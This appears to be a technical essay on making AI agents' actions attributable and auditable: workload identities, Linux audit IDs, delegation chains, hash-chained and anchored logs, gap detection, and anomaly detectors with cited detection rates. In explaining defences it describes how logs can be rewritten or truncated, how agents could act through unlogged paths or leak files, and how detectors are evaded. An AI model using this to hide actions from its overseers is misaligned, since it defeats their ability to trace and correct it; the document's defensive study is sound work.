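When a new sandbox starts, the agent's process requests a credential from SPIRE, so nobody has to put a lasting password into the sandbox. SPIRE checks properties of the process that the organization's own infrastructure can confirm, such as the machine and container it is running in. If they match a registered description, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token and renews it automatically. The process presents this credential to other services inside the organization, and their logs could then contain a name like `example.com/training/job-881/r-4471`.

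The organization chooses the names, so it has to include the run in each sandbox's name. If every sandbox in the job is named `example.com/training/job-881`, the logs identify only the job. The organization also needs a register that maps the job to its owner, the builder of the task and the dates of the run. It has to keep the register after the sandbox is gone, or the log will contain a valid name that can't be traced to anyone.

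A workload identity credential authenticates the container and not the content, as Otsuka and colleagues put it. It shows that a process in the sandbox for `r-4471` made the call, but not whether the process was following the assigned task, planted text or an instruction from another agent. Workload identity also works best within one organization. An outside file-hosting company cannot see the machines that SPIRE checked, so it must either trust the issuing organization or rely on a different credential.

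The two approaches can be combined for an employee's agent. The harness can use the run's workload credential as the `actor_token` if the authorization server accepts it. The resulting token would name Dana as the subject and `docs-agent/r-4471` as the actor, so auditors could trace the agent's actions to both the person and the workspace.

### The login identifier on Linux

Commands that stay on the machine carry no token, so the operating system has to identify who ran them. Linux gives each process a user ID that determines what it may do, but a command run through `sudo` gets a different user's ID, usually that of the administrator account `root`. Linux therefore keeps a second value for auditing, the login identifier, which appears in audit records as `auid`. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files* explains that the system assigns this identifier at login and that every later process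 inherits it, even after a change of user.

Walsh (2018), in *Podman*, demonstrates this with `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds protected versions of users' passwords. He logged in as `dwalsh`, became `root` and changed the file's timestamp. He then did the same from containers started with two different programs, Podman and Docker. The audit records contained these values:

```
how the change was made    uid     auid
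directly, as root          root    dwalsh
from a Podman container    root    dwalsh
from a Docker container    root    unset
```

The difference comes from which process started the container. Podman's command starts the container as its own child process, so the container inherits Walsh's login identifier. Docker's command sends a request to a background service, which starts the container. Nobody logged in to start that service, so its login identifier was never set, and the container inherits the unset value, stored as 4294967295, the largest number that fits in the field. Walsh warns that if an attacker then removed the container, the system would hold no trace of who changed the file.

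If Dana starts the harness from her own terminal, `publish.sh` and the programs it starts all carry her login identifier, even if the agent uses `sudo`. The identifier ties the upload to her login but doesn't show whether she or the agent started it. Linux also records a session number for each login. Grubb (2017), a Red Hat engineer, explains on the Linux audit mailing list that processes inherit this number too, and that it can tie an action to a particular login. Starting the agent in its own login session would give its commands a different number from the ones Dana types.

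A wrong identifier is worse than an unset one. In *Dropping auid for daemons started via sudo*, Grubb (2010) answers an administrator who had logged in, switched to another account and started an application. The application's background processes then opened files for other people, and the audit log attributed every access to the administrator. If an administrator restarted an agent service by hand, the log would likewise attribute every agent's commands to that administrator. Grubb rejects letting such a service discard the identifier, because an attacker could use the same feature to hide who did something. His solution is to have the system's service manager start the service, which leaves the identifier unset. The audit log then doesn't identify a person, so the harness has to record which container it started for which run and person.

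Some organizations discard these records. *Question on the unset user in audit* (2013), a thread on the same mailing list, discusses a rule that drops every event with an unset login identifier to filter out routine system activity, such as mounting disks at startup. If a background service starts the agents' containers, that rule would also drop the agents' commands.

An administrator can also change the login identifier, according to the 2013 thread, although Walsh writes that a process can set it only once. Linux records the change, but according to the same thread, the system is not designed to guard against a malicious administrator. The identifier is therefore good evidence about an agent running under an ordinary account, but weaker evidence about one with administrator rights.

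### When one agent starts another

Suppose Dana asks a planning agent to release a new version of a product. The planning agent starts `docs-agent` to handle the documentation, and `docs-agent` runs `publish.sh`. OAuth tokens can represent this chain by placing one `act` claim inside another:

```
"sub": "dana@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "docs-agent/r-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "planning-agent/r-4466" }
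}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the call, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Longer chains have more levels. The token doesn't hold everything an investigator would want, so the harness has to pass on some identifiers itself.

| Identifier to pass on | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|
| The person's identity | Whose authority the agents were using |
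| An identifier for the original request | A way to find every run that the request led to |
| The parent's run identifier | The transcript of the agent that gave the instruction |
| The tool call that started the child | The exact point in that transcript |
| The permissions given to the child | The limits to compare the command with |

Suppose the planning agent puts its instruction in a queue, and `docs-agent` picks it up and signs in with only its own credential. The file-hosting service records `docs-agent`. The transcript for `r-4471` begins with "Publish the docs", which looks like a request a person typed. If planted text on a web page prompted the instruction, the evidence is in the planning agent's transcript, `r-4466`, but no record links `r-4471` to it. An investigator would have to search the other agents' transcripts for a matching message from around that time, and might not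 realize that another agent was involved.

A broken chain can easily go unnoticed. Jones and colleagues require services to treat earlier actors as information only and ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. So if a system leaves out the planning agent, the upload still works without an error. The organization has to test for missing links, for example by starting a harmless chain of three agents and checking whether the last service's log leads back to the first request.

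Relying on the chain in a token also means trusting the server that wrote it. Otsuka and colleagues consider OAuth adequate for one delegation but find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several. They also want each delegation to narrow the permissions, so that `docs-agent` could not receive rights that Dana never gave the planning agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several proposals in this area, including AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls. That would give an investigator more precise evidence than a permission covering the whole run.

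Revocation is also harder in a chain. `docs-agent` might work for both the planning agent and a separate translation agent. VERA, another system in the survey, treats delegations as links in a graph. If an administrator cancels the link from the planning agent, `docs-agent` keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authorization supports it, so the translation work isn't interrupted. The log should therefore record which chain each call relied on. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a later upload used the cancelled authority.

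### Whether every agent should have its own identity

Separate identities make it easier to attribute actions to an agent and to contain one that misbehaves. If 40 agents share an account and one misbehaves, the security team must either leave the account open while it investigates or cut off all 40. If each agent has its own credentials, the team can stop only the one that misbehaved. It can also give each agent only the permissions its task needs, which makes a strange request easier to recognize. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that each agent should have a unique identity, a named owner, an approval record and a mapping to its credentials. The owner matters most when an agent runs on a schedule with no user present.

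*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would let outside services check these facts too. It combines the agent's identity and properties, the user's details, the permissions and their limits, and signatures for verifying all of it. A service could confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action. The paper also suggests separate credentials for separate contexts, such as office work and personal errands. A service's log would then show which context a request came from, even when the person and the assistant are the same.

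*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority for each transaction against the same organizational record that governs human delegates, and then issuing a single-use credential. A log entry with that credential would correspond to one authorization. The paper also describes earlier work arguing that each running instance of an AI system should carry an identifier that links it to an accountable party.

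The main objection is the number of identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 of them for every human one. If each agent in the organization with 2,000 agents does 20 runs a day, a separate identity for every run would mean 40,000 new credentials daily. Nobody could approve or review these by hand, and if they were ordinary API keys, each would be another secret that could leak. Vendors' systems for managing agent identities also work poorly together, so one agent may need several identities for different services.

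Issuing more identities doesn't necessarily improve attribution. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes services that let any client register itself and receive credentials. Each client gets its own identifier, but nothing links that identifier to a real developer or organization. An investigator who finds the identifier in a log can group the client's actions but can't tell whom to contact.

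These objections are strong against permanent keys that people create and track manually, but weaker against credentials that the infrastructure issues when a run starts and lets expire when it ends, because managing 40,000 automatic certificates takes little more work than managing 400. Keeping the register of owners accurate as people change jobs and projects close still takes a lot of work, but this seems worthwhile for agents that can change files, publish material or reach sensitive data. For an agent that only summarizes public documents, one identity for the whole deployment and a good transcript may be enough.

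*Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends deleting a retired agent's identity and permissions from every connected system so that nobody can use them again. But if this also deletes the only record that `docs-agent` belonged to Dana's team, last year's logs become harder to interpret. The organization can delete the credentials and permissions but archive the agent's name, owner and dates of operation. It should also never reuse the agent's name.

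## Keeping the records complete and protected from change

The register that links `docs-agent` to Dana's team only helps if the log entries naming `docs-agent` are reliable. Each entry must have been true when the logger wrote it and unchanged since, and no entry may be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that organizations commonly make. Completeness and protection from tampering need different safeguards.

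| Property | How it could fail in the upload example | Main safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Someone changes `customers.csv` to `readme.txt` in the process records | Hash chain, with its latest hash stored elsewhere | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Complete | The entry for `curl` never reaches the log | Sequence numbers, heartbeats, comparison with an independent record | Actions that no recorder observed |
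| True when written | The harness records "Published." although the upload failed | Independent record of the same action | Errors that both records share |

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it can't show that the log is complete or accurate, because the logger computes the hashes from whatever text it receives. An event that is never sent to the logger doesn't affect the hashes, and a false entry gets a hash as valid as a true one's. An independent record can reveal missing and false entries, but it needs its own hash chain because someone could alter it later.

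### Hash chains

A hash function, written $H$, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated value, and for a function like SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. A hash chain feeds each hash into the next one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. *Mandato* (2026) uses this construction to log decisions about whether to allow an agent's call.

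Take three records from the upload. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

```
      record                                 stored hash
r1    10:14:02 start publish.sh              7c1e
r2    10:14:02 read notes/customers.csv      a94b
r3    10:14:03 connect files.example.com     3f06
```

Suppose someone wants to hide the customer list and edits the second record. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning:

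```
      record                                 stored    recomputed
r1    10:14:02 start publish.sh              7c1e      7c1e
r2    10:14:02 read notes/readme.txt         a94b      d250
r3    10:14:03 connect files.example.com     3f06      81ce
```

The mismatch at `r2` reveals the edit. Replacing `a94b` with `d250` only moves the mismatch to `r3`, because the hash of `r3` depends on the hash of `r2`. But the person can replace `3f06` with `81ce` too. $H$ is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute every hash from `r2` onward, and the rebuilt chain passes the check.

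To prevent this, the organization regularly copies the latest hash to a place the person cannot change, a practice called anchoring. If an auditor holds `3f06`, a chain ending in `81ce` is evidence of a rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions from a separate machine, provides the latest hash on request so operators can put it in write-once storage or a public log. According to the paper, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table undetected without such an anchor.

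Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers in *Agent Flight Recorder* on a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the change at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in their version stores only the previous entry's hash, so no entry stores the hash of the last one. With the formula above, an edit to the last record would be detectable, but deleting it would not. They also created a second, internally consistent version of the history. No check without an anchor detected it, but comparison with the anchored hashes did at all ten positions.

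Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite whatever came after the latest anchor. The organization with 2,000 agents makes about seven tool calls a second, so if it anchors the log every minute, up to about 420 calls can be rewritten before the next anchor. Where the anchor goes depends on whom the organization has to convince. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, and a public log or timestamping service suitable when both sides have agreed on one beforehand. For disputes between organizations that have no agreed neutral party, they recommend a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. With an anchor every 100 events, they project a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchains and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain.

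### Proving that one record is in the log

Checking one old record against the latest anchor requires reading every record after it. This is slow in a large log, and an organization may not want to show an outside investigator a million unrelated records. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                 root = H(E ∥ F)
                /               \
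        E = H(A ∥ B)         F = H(C ∥ D)
          /     \              /     \
     A=H(r1)  B=H(r2)     C=H(r3)  D=H(r4)
```

To prove that `r2` is in this log, the organization gives the investigator `r2` and the hashes `A` and `F`, but none of the other records. The investigator computes `B` from `r2`, then `E` from `A` and `B`, then the root from `E` and `F`, and compares the result with an anchored root. Each level of the tree doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a proof for one record among 1,000,000 takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

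A logger can also use a Merkle tree to prove that no entries were changed or removed as the log grew. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design in which the logger must prove that an event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events a second. The 2,000 agents average around 980 tool calls and process events a second, including those from software builds, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

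These proofs help only if someone requests them. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot provide the proof, that is evidence that it is not operating correctly. An organization could do the same for its agents' records by having its log store return a signed receipt for each one and keeping the receipts elsewhere. A scheduled job could then pick a few hundred old receipts every night and request the proofs.

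### A store that the agent cannot change

Hashes can't restore a deleted record, though they reveal the deletion. An agent that can write to its own log could delete entries, deliberately or while clearing disk space, and the investigator would know only that entries were missing. The organization therefore needs a copy of the log that the agent's credentials cannot overwrite or delete.

A small collector program, running under a different account from the agent, can send each record to a store on another system as soon as the record is created. The collector's credential should only let it add records. The people who administer the agents should not also administer the store, and the store should block deletion until the retention period ends. Sending records immediately matters because an agent that takes over its machine can falsify whatever the collector sends afterwards, but it cannot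 change records already sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which can protect the earlier history after an attacker takes over the whole machine but cannot guarantee that new entries are true.

For dangerous tools, the harness can send the proposed call to the store and wait for confirmation of receipt before running it. A command that takes over the machine would then already be recorded in the store. But the agent stops working whenever the store is unavailable, so for routine commands it makes more sense to hold records on the machine during an outage and mark them as late.

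Keeping the records on a separate machine does not make them independent of the organization. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator of an append-only log if it runs within the same trust domain. This matters little when a company investigates its own agents, but it matters more when another company claims that those agents broke into its systems.

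### Finding gaps

The collector can number each machine's records in order. If the store receives records 409, 410 and 413, then 411 and 412 are missing. The collector has to assign the numbers when it creates the records. If the store assigned them on arrival, a record lost on the way would leave no gap. The check in aiAuthZ reports gaps in the sequence separately from hashes that don't match, which helps an investigator tell missing records from altered ones.

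Sequence numbers don't reveal missing records at the end of a log. If the last record is number 413, the agent may have finished its work, or the collector may have stopped. A heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, can distinguish the two. Suppose the collector sends one every 30 seconds with the latest sequence number. If a heartbeat gives 420 but the store has nothing after 413, seven records are missing. If the heartbeats stop, the collector or its connection has failed. The alarm for missing heartbeats has to run on a different machine from the one it monitors.

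Gaps in a log can occur without tampering, because overloaded kernels lose events and networks fail. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a storage migration destroyed an hour of approval records, and one email from that hour has no approval on record. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error because the email may have been approved. The report should say that no one can tell whether it was approved, and should list the lost log as a separate failure.

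Sequence numbers and heartbeats do not reveal an action that the collector never observed. In another of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and records three external emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that was not logged, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account.

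Zhao also proves that no check of the agent's log alone could have settled whether every email had approval. Suppose the agent sends three approved emails in a month and logs them. If it also sent an unapproved fourth without logging it, the log would be identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases. A method that confirms that every email had approval in the first case would wrongly confirm it in the second. Signing or anchoring the log does not help, because the signed entries would be identical too. *Mandato* therefore goes too far in claiming that its log lets an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor can verify that no decision recorded before the last outside timestamp has disappeared, but not that every action passed through *Mandato*.

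Proving a violation takes less evidence than ruling one out. If an agent needs approval to send emails, one genuine email from it and a complete approval log with no matching approval are enough to show that it broke the rule. To show that the agent never broke the rule, an auditor needs evidence covering every email, such as the log of a gateway that every email had to pass through.

### Whether an entry was true

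In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects false records written by the harness itself. They added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered the harness so that its record left out the model's reply in 14 runs and included a sentence the model never produced in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check. A ledger kept outside the harness, which logged processes, file changes and traffic with the model, exposed all 28.

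The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection in the transcript. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

In their most realistic test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records. Comparing ledger and transcript in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less effective in an earlier set, where groups of three people, deciding by majority, recognized 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for days, but they are the best evidence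 here that a second record is worth the resources it takes.

The second record has to come from a separate observation of the action. If the harness sends its transcript to a remote store, the organization only has another copy of the same record. A log of the traffic with the model can also be false. Dai and colleagues changed the output of failing tests to a pass before either the model or the transcript received it, so the traffic log contained the same false result. The process records still held the tests' exit codes, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

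### Clocks

Comparing records from different machines usually depends on their times. Suppose 1,200 agents each issue a command every 20 seconds:

$$\frac{1{,}200}{20} = 60 \text{ commands per second}$$

An outside service logs a suspicious request at 10:14:03. If its clock and the agents' clocks differ by up to 2 seconds in either direction, the command could have come at any point in a 4-second window:

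$$60 \times 4 = 240 \text{ candidates}$$

If each clock can be off by 2 seconds, the two can differ by 4 seconds, and the number of candidates doubles to 480. Reducing the difference to 10 milliseconds leaves 1.2 candidates on average, but agents often work in bursts, so a busy moment could still have a dozen. A run identifier in the service's log would avoid the problem.

The store should keep both the time the machine reported and the time the record arrived. Comparing the two times for each heartbeat shows how far a machine's clock drifts, so an investigator can correct for it. Arrival times also limit backdating. A timestamp from an outside service shows that a record existed by a certain moment, though not when the action happened. Within one machine, sequence numbers show the order in which the collector created the records, even if someone resets the clock.

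### How long to keep the records

Deleting old entries normally breaks a hash chain. To avoid this, aiAuthZ clears only the encrypted content of an old entry and keeps the rest, including the decision on the call and a hash of the content. The chain still verifies because its hashes don't depend on the encrypted content. The system also adds an entry recording the erasure, so an investigator can tell a planned deletion from a missing record.

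This makes it practical to keep log entries and full transcripts for different periods. In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a log entry took 512 bytes. At that size, a year of tool calls from the 2,000 agents takes about 112 GB, so an organization can keep these entries for many years. Full transcripts take more space and contain personal data, which are reasons to delete them sooner. But if the organization deletes transcripts after 30 days and discovers an incident after 60, it will know which commands ran but may have lost the planted text that caused them. It should keep the full text for longer than incidents typically take to discover, and for at least any legal minimum. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as an investigation starts, and it should keep the anchors for as long as the entries they protect.

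### What proposals for agent records have shown

*AGENTSAFE* calls for a cryptographic signature on every tool call and decision, an append-only ledger to hold them, and the graph that joins prompts to outcomes. The paper presents no working system and no results, only a plan to validate the design with 50 to 100 test scenarios. The planned metrics include how often the controls block prompt injection and how reliably an operator can interrupt the agent, but not whether the ledger reveals tampering. The proposal also does not specify who holds the signing key, and an agent that can use the key can sign a false record.

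*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small Python library that writes training, deployment and approval events to a file with a SHA-256 hash chain. A verifier reports the first entry that doesn't match. The library records approvals in the same sequence as technical events, so an investigator can see whether permission came before or after a change. Its ready-made connections cover model training and requests to a deployed model, so an organization would have to add its own logging of shell commands.

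Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their logging library as modest, but they report no measurements and no tampering tests. Their proposed design includes signatures, write-once storage and outside anchoring, but the library has none of these. Without them, someone with write access can rebuild the hash chain. Ojewale and colleagues also say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. This is wrong for a chain without an anchor, because removing the last ten lines leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification.

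Agent Flight Recorder has more evidence behind it. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, a negligible delay next to a model call that takes seconds. Most of the events were synthetic, and the check on real agent runs covered only 38 runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of the system. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to disable the recording unnoticed, but they leave it to future work.

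## Detecting unusual agent actions in a sandbox

The organization with 2,000 agents produces 600,000 tool calls a day, so nobody would have noticed the line showing that `tar` read `customers.csv`. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that what matters is whether a company would catch a misbehaving agent, since owning a system full of logs isn't the same as having visibility.

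Anomaly detection means using a program to flag actions that depart from a rule, a statistical baseline or the assigned task. The program's detection rate is the share of unauthorized actions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

### Four methods

| Method | Input | Decision rule | Typical misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One event | Flag a match with a written pattern, such as a forbidden destination | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Permitted actions that fit a broad pattern |
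| Statistical baseline | Counts and sizes for one workspace or agent | Flag values far outside the usual range, and things that happen for the first time | Slow changes, misuse of ordinary size | New projects, busy days |
| Sequence or graph model | The order of actions, or the links between processes, files and connections | Flag combinations absent from normal records | Misuse that follows the normal steps | New ways of doing permitted work |
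| Second language model | The task and the records of the run | Flag actions that the model judges harmful or outside the task | Actions whose records lack the decisive detail | Permitted work that sounds suspicious |

Fixed rules are fast, and their alerts are easy to explain. They work best where no legitimate action could match. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives an example from a design for agents on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. If a sandbox should hold no login credentials, a kernel-level monitor can end any process that tries to open the path where they would be. In the upload example, a list of forbidden destinations would not have helped, because `files.example.com` was the right place for the documentation. A rule about `customers.csv` would have worked, but only if someone had known the file was in the `notes` folder.

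For a statistical baseline, the same design uses the logs of Kubernetes' control interface, separated by agent identity. New kinds of operation, access to new parts of the system and abnormal call rates raise alerts. This is another reason to give agents their own identities, since a baseline for the shared account `docs-upload` would mix the habits of 40 agents. Suppose `docs-agent` has its own account, and its uploads average 12 KB with a standard deviation of 3 KB. The archive containing the customer list was 48 KB:

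$$z = \frac{48 - 12}{3} = 12$$

A common threshold is 3, so this upload would raise an alert, as would the first upload after Dana adds screenshots to the documentation. An agent that added a few customer records to each upload might stay under the threshold while gradually raising the average. Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker could teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

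The sequence approach comes from Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded programs' system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel, during normal use. For each call, they stored which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to a fixed limit. Their worked example uses a limit of three places:

```
normal   open  read  mmap  mmap  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
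new      open  read  mmap  open  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
```

The new trace differs from the normal one in one call, but this produces four pairs that never occurred in the normal trace, such as `read` followed two places later by `open`. Four of the 18 pairs checked are therefore mismatches, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues ran their main test on `sendmail`, a mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal behaviour, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs of calls. In traces of successful attacks on `sendmail`, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the pairs were new. They left tests on a busy mail server for later, so these results don't include a false-positive rate for everyday use.

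Forrest and colleagues attribute the stability to a program's unchanging code, which makes its system calls at fixed places. A harness also has fixed code, and *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) includes a detector that looks for previously unseen six-call sequences in agents' core processes. The commands that a model chooses aren't fixed in this way. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who uses another person's account, and an agent working under Dana's login is in much the same position.

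A provenance graph links processes, files and connections, so it can join events far apart in time. In the upload example, a path leads from the customer list through `tar` to the archive, and from there through `curl` to an outside service. If earlier uploads contained only the `docs` folder, a graph model could flag this path regardless of the archive's size. But if the script had been packing the customer list all along, the leak would be part of the baseline.

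A second language model doesn't need a history. It can compare the request to publish the documentation with the record of `tar` reading `customers.csv`, if it receives both. It can't identify the leak from the harness transcript alone, which contains `./publish.sh` and the reply "Published."

### What studies of agents have measured

Detectors built for ordinary computers can be tested on decades of data, but *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) finds that the main datasets include no language-model agents. Researchers have therefore had to assemble their own datasets.

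*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls and splits each run into short units. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as a complaint of knee pain before a referral to orthopedics. The method flags a new run as abnormal if it contains an unknown unit, or a known one under the wrong conditions. The paper tests it on an agent that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each.

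They report precision, the share of alerts that were correct, instead of a false-positive rate. Their accuracy figures match a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, so the missing rate follows from the others. For the clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it is

$$\text{detection rate} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.963 \times \frac{0.033}{0.967} \approx 3.3\%$$

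With the weakest of the five language models, it comes to 36%, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method at a technology company, where it found 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the company's red team had created. They give no count of false alarms for this trial. The agent always worked through the same five stages, and one of the attacks reversed the last two. Such a change is easy to notice in a fixed workflow, but it would be much weaker evidence of an attack on a coding agent, which may reasonably run its tests before or after writing its report.

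*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) classifies whole sessions after they end. One dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. The best classifier by overall ranking used the text of the tools' arguments and replies, and caught 92.7% of attacks with 7.1% false positives. A detector limited to tool names, reply lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logs that record tool names but not arguments therefore give a detector little information for identifying attacks.

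The better result warrants caution. The attacked sessions all came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned that model's style. Attacks that changed only a tool's input were also much harder to detect. A graph-based version caught 36.8% of the 57 such sessions in its test. These attacks are probably the closest match to an agent that runs an ordinary tool on the wrong file. On a more varied dataset, ATBench, the same type of classifier caught 64.3% of attacks with 27.4% false positives.

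*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) combines fixed rules with a second language model. The rules flag risky actions before they run, and the model examines each one together with the preceding trace. The test replayed 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office work. Checking only the flagged actions detected 72.8% of the unsafe runs, compared with 81.5% for checking every action, and used about 70% fewer tokens.

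| Study | Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Clinic agent, five models | 93–97% | 3–36% (calculated) |
| Liu and colleagues | Purchasing agent, five models | 71–93% | 1–22% (calculated) |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAgentSafety, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAgentSafety, selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% |

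The 72.8% includes 14 unsafe runs that the method flagged only because the company providing the second model refused to process the request, which Zhang and colleagues count as an alarm. In one case, removing the word "silently" from a request for regular screenshots avoided the refusal. Without these alarms, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but a refusal is weak evidence of how well the model understood the trace.

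The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The 5.9% is four of 68 safe runs, but on a separate validation set the method wrongly flagged eight of 33, or 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues also left out runs where the benchmark's two labels disagreed, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

The missed runs show that detection depends on logging. Ten unsafe runs went undetected only when the rules selected the actions, and in five of these the rules had skipped the action that mattered. Two of those five skipped actions were browser clicks that the benchmark had logged by element number, without the text of the button or link.

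### When unauthorized commands are rare

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds very good. Suppose, though, that an organization's agents run 1,000,000 commands a day, of which 10 are unauthorized. A detector that catches 90% of these flags 9. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 commands, which is about 1,000 false alerts. If someone picks an alert at random, the probability that it is genuine is

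$$P(\text{unauthorized} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Detecting unusual agent actions runs into the base-rate problem. Harmless commands are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. Axelsson considered a similar case with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions affecting 10 records each. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. With 70% detection and the same false-positive rate, that share falls only to 58%, so reducing false alarms helps far more than catching a few more intrusions.

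Axelsson chose a strict target because people stop responding to unreliable alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false.

A second check can reduce the alerts to a manageable number. Suppose it examines only the commands the first one flags, also catches 90%, and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

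| | Unauthorized | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All commands | 10 | 999,990 |
| First check flags | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Second check also flags | about 8 | about 10 |

One person can investigate 18 alerts a day, and nearly half of them would be genuine. About one more command a day would be missed.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that both react to the word "delete" in a file name. If the second check flags 1% of all harmless commands, or about 10,000 a day, these could include all 1,000 that the first check wrongly flagged. The second check would then remove none of the false alerts. The organization should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on the first check's actual alerts, because the rate on ordinary commands could be far lower.

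Shared mistakes have a different effect if the organization runs both checks on everything and alerts when either one flags a problem. Two independent checks would together catch 9.9 of the 10 unauthorized commands on average, but two checks that missed the same commands would catch only 9. Combining a language model that reads the transcript with a rule based on process records seems more likely to avoid shared misses than using two similar models to read the same text.

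The rates in the studies look less promising for the organization with 2,000 agents, which has about 40,000 runs a day. If 10 of those runs contain an unauthorized command, a 72.8% detection rate would find about 7 of them, and a 5.9% false positive rate would add about 2,360 false alerts. These detectors are useful for deciding which runs to check further, but nobody could investigate every alert.

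### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

`sendmail` does the same job every day, but a coding agent might fix a web page in the morning and rebuild a database in the afternoon, so its normal behavior is harder to define. Zavrak's results show how easily a test can miss this problem. The detector without text scored 0.898 when sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, but only 0.640 on entirely new tasks. It had apparently learned which tools belonged to which task, which is little help when the tasks change.

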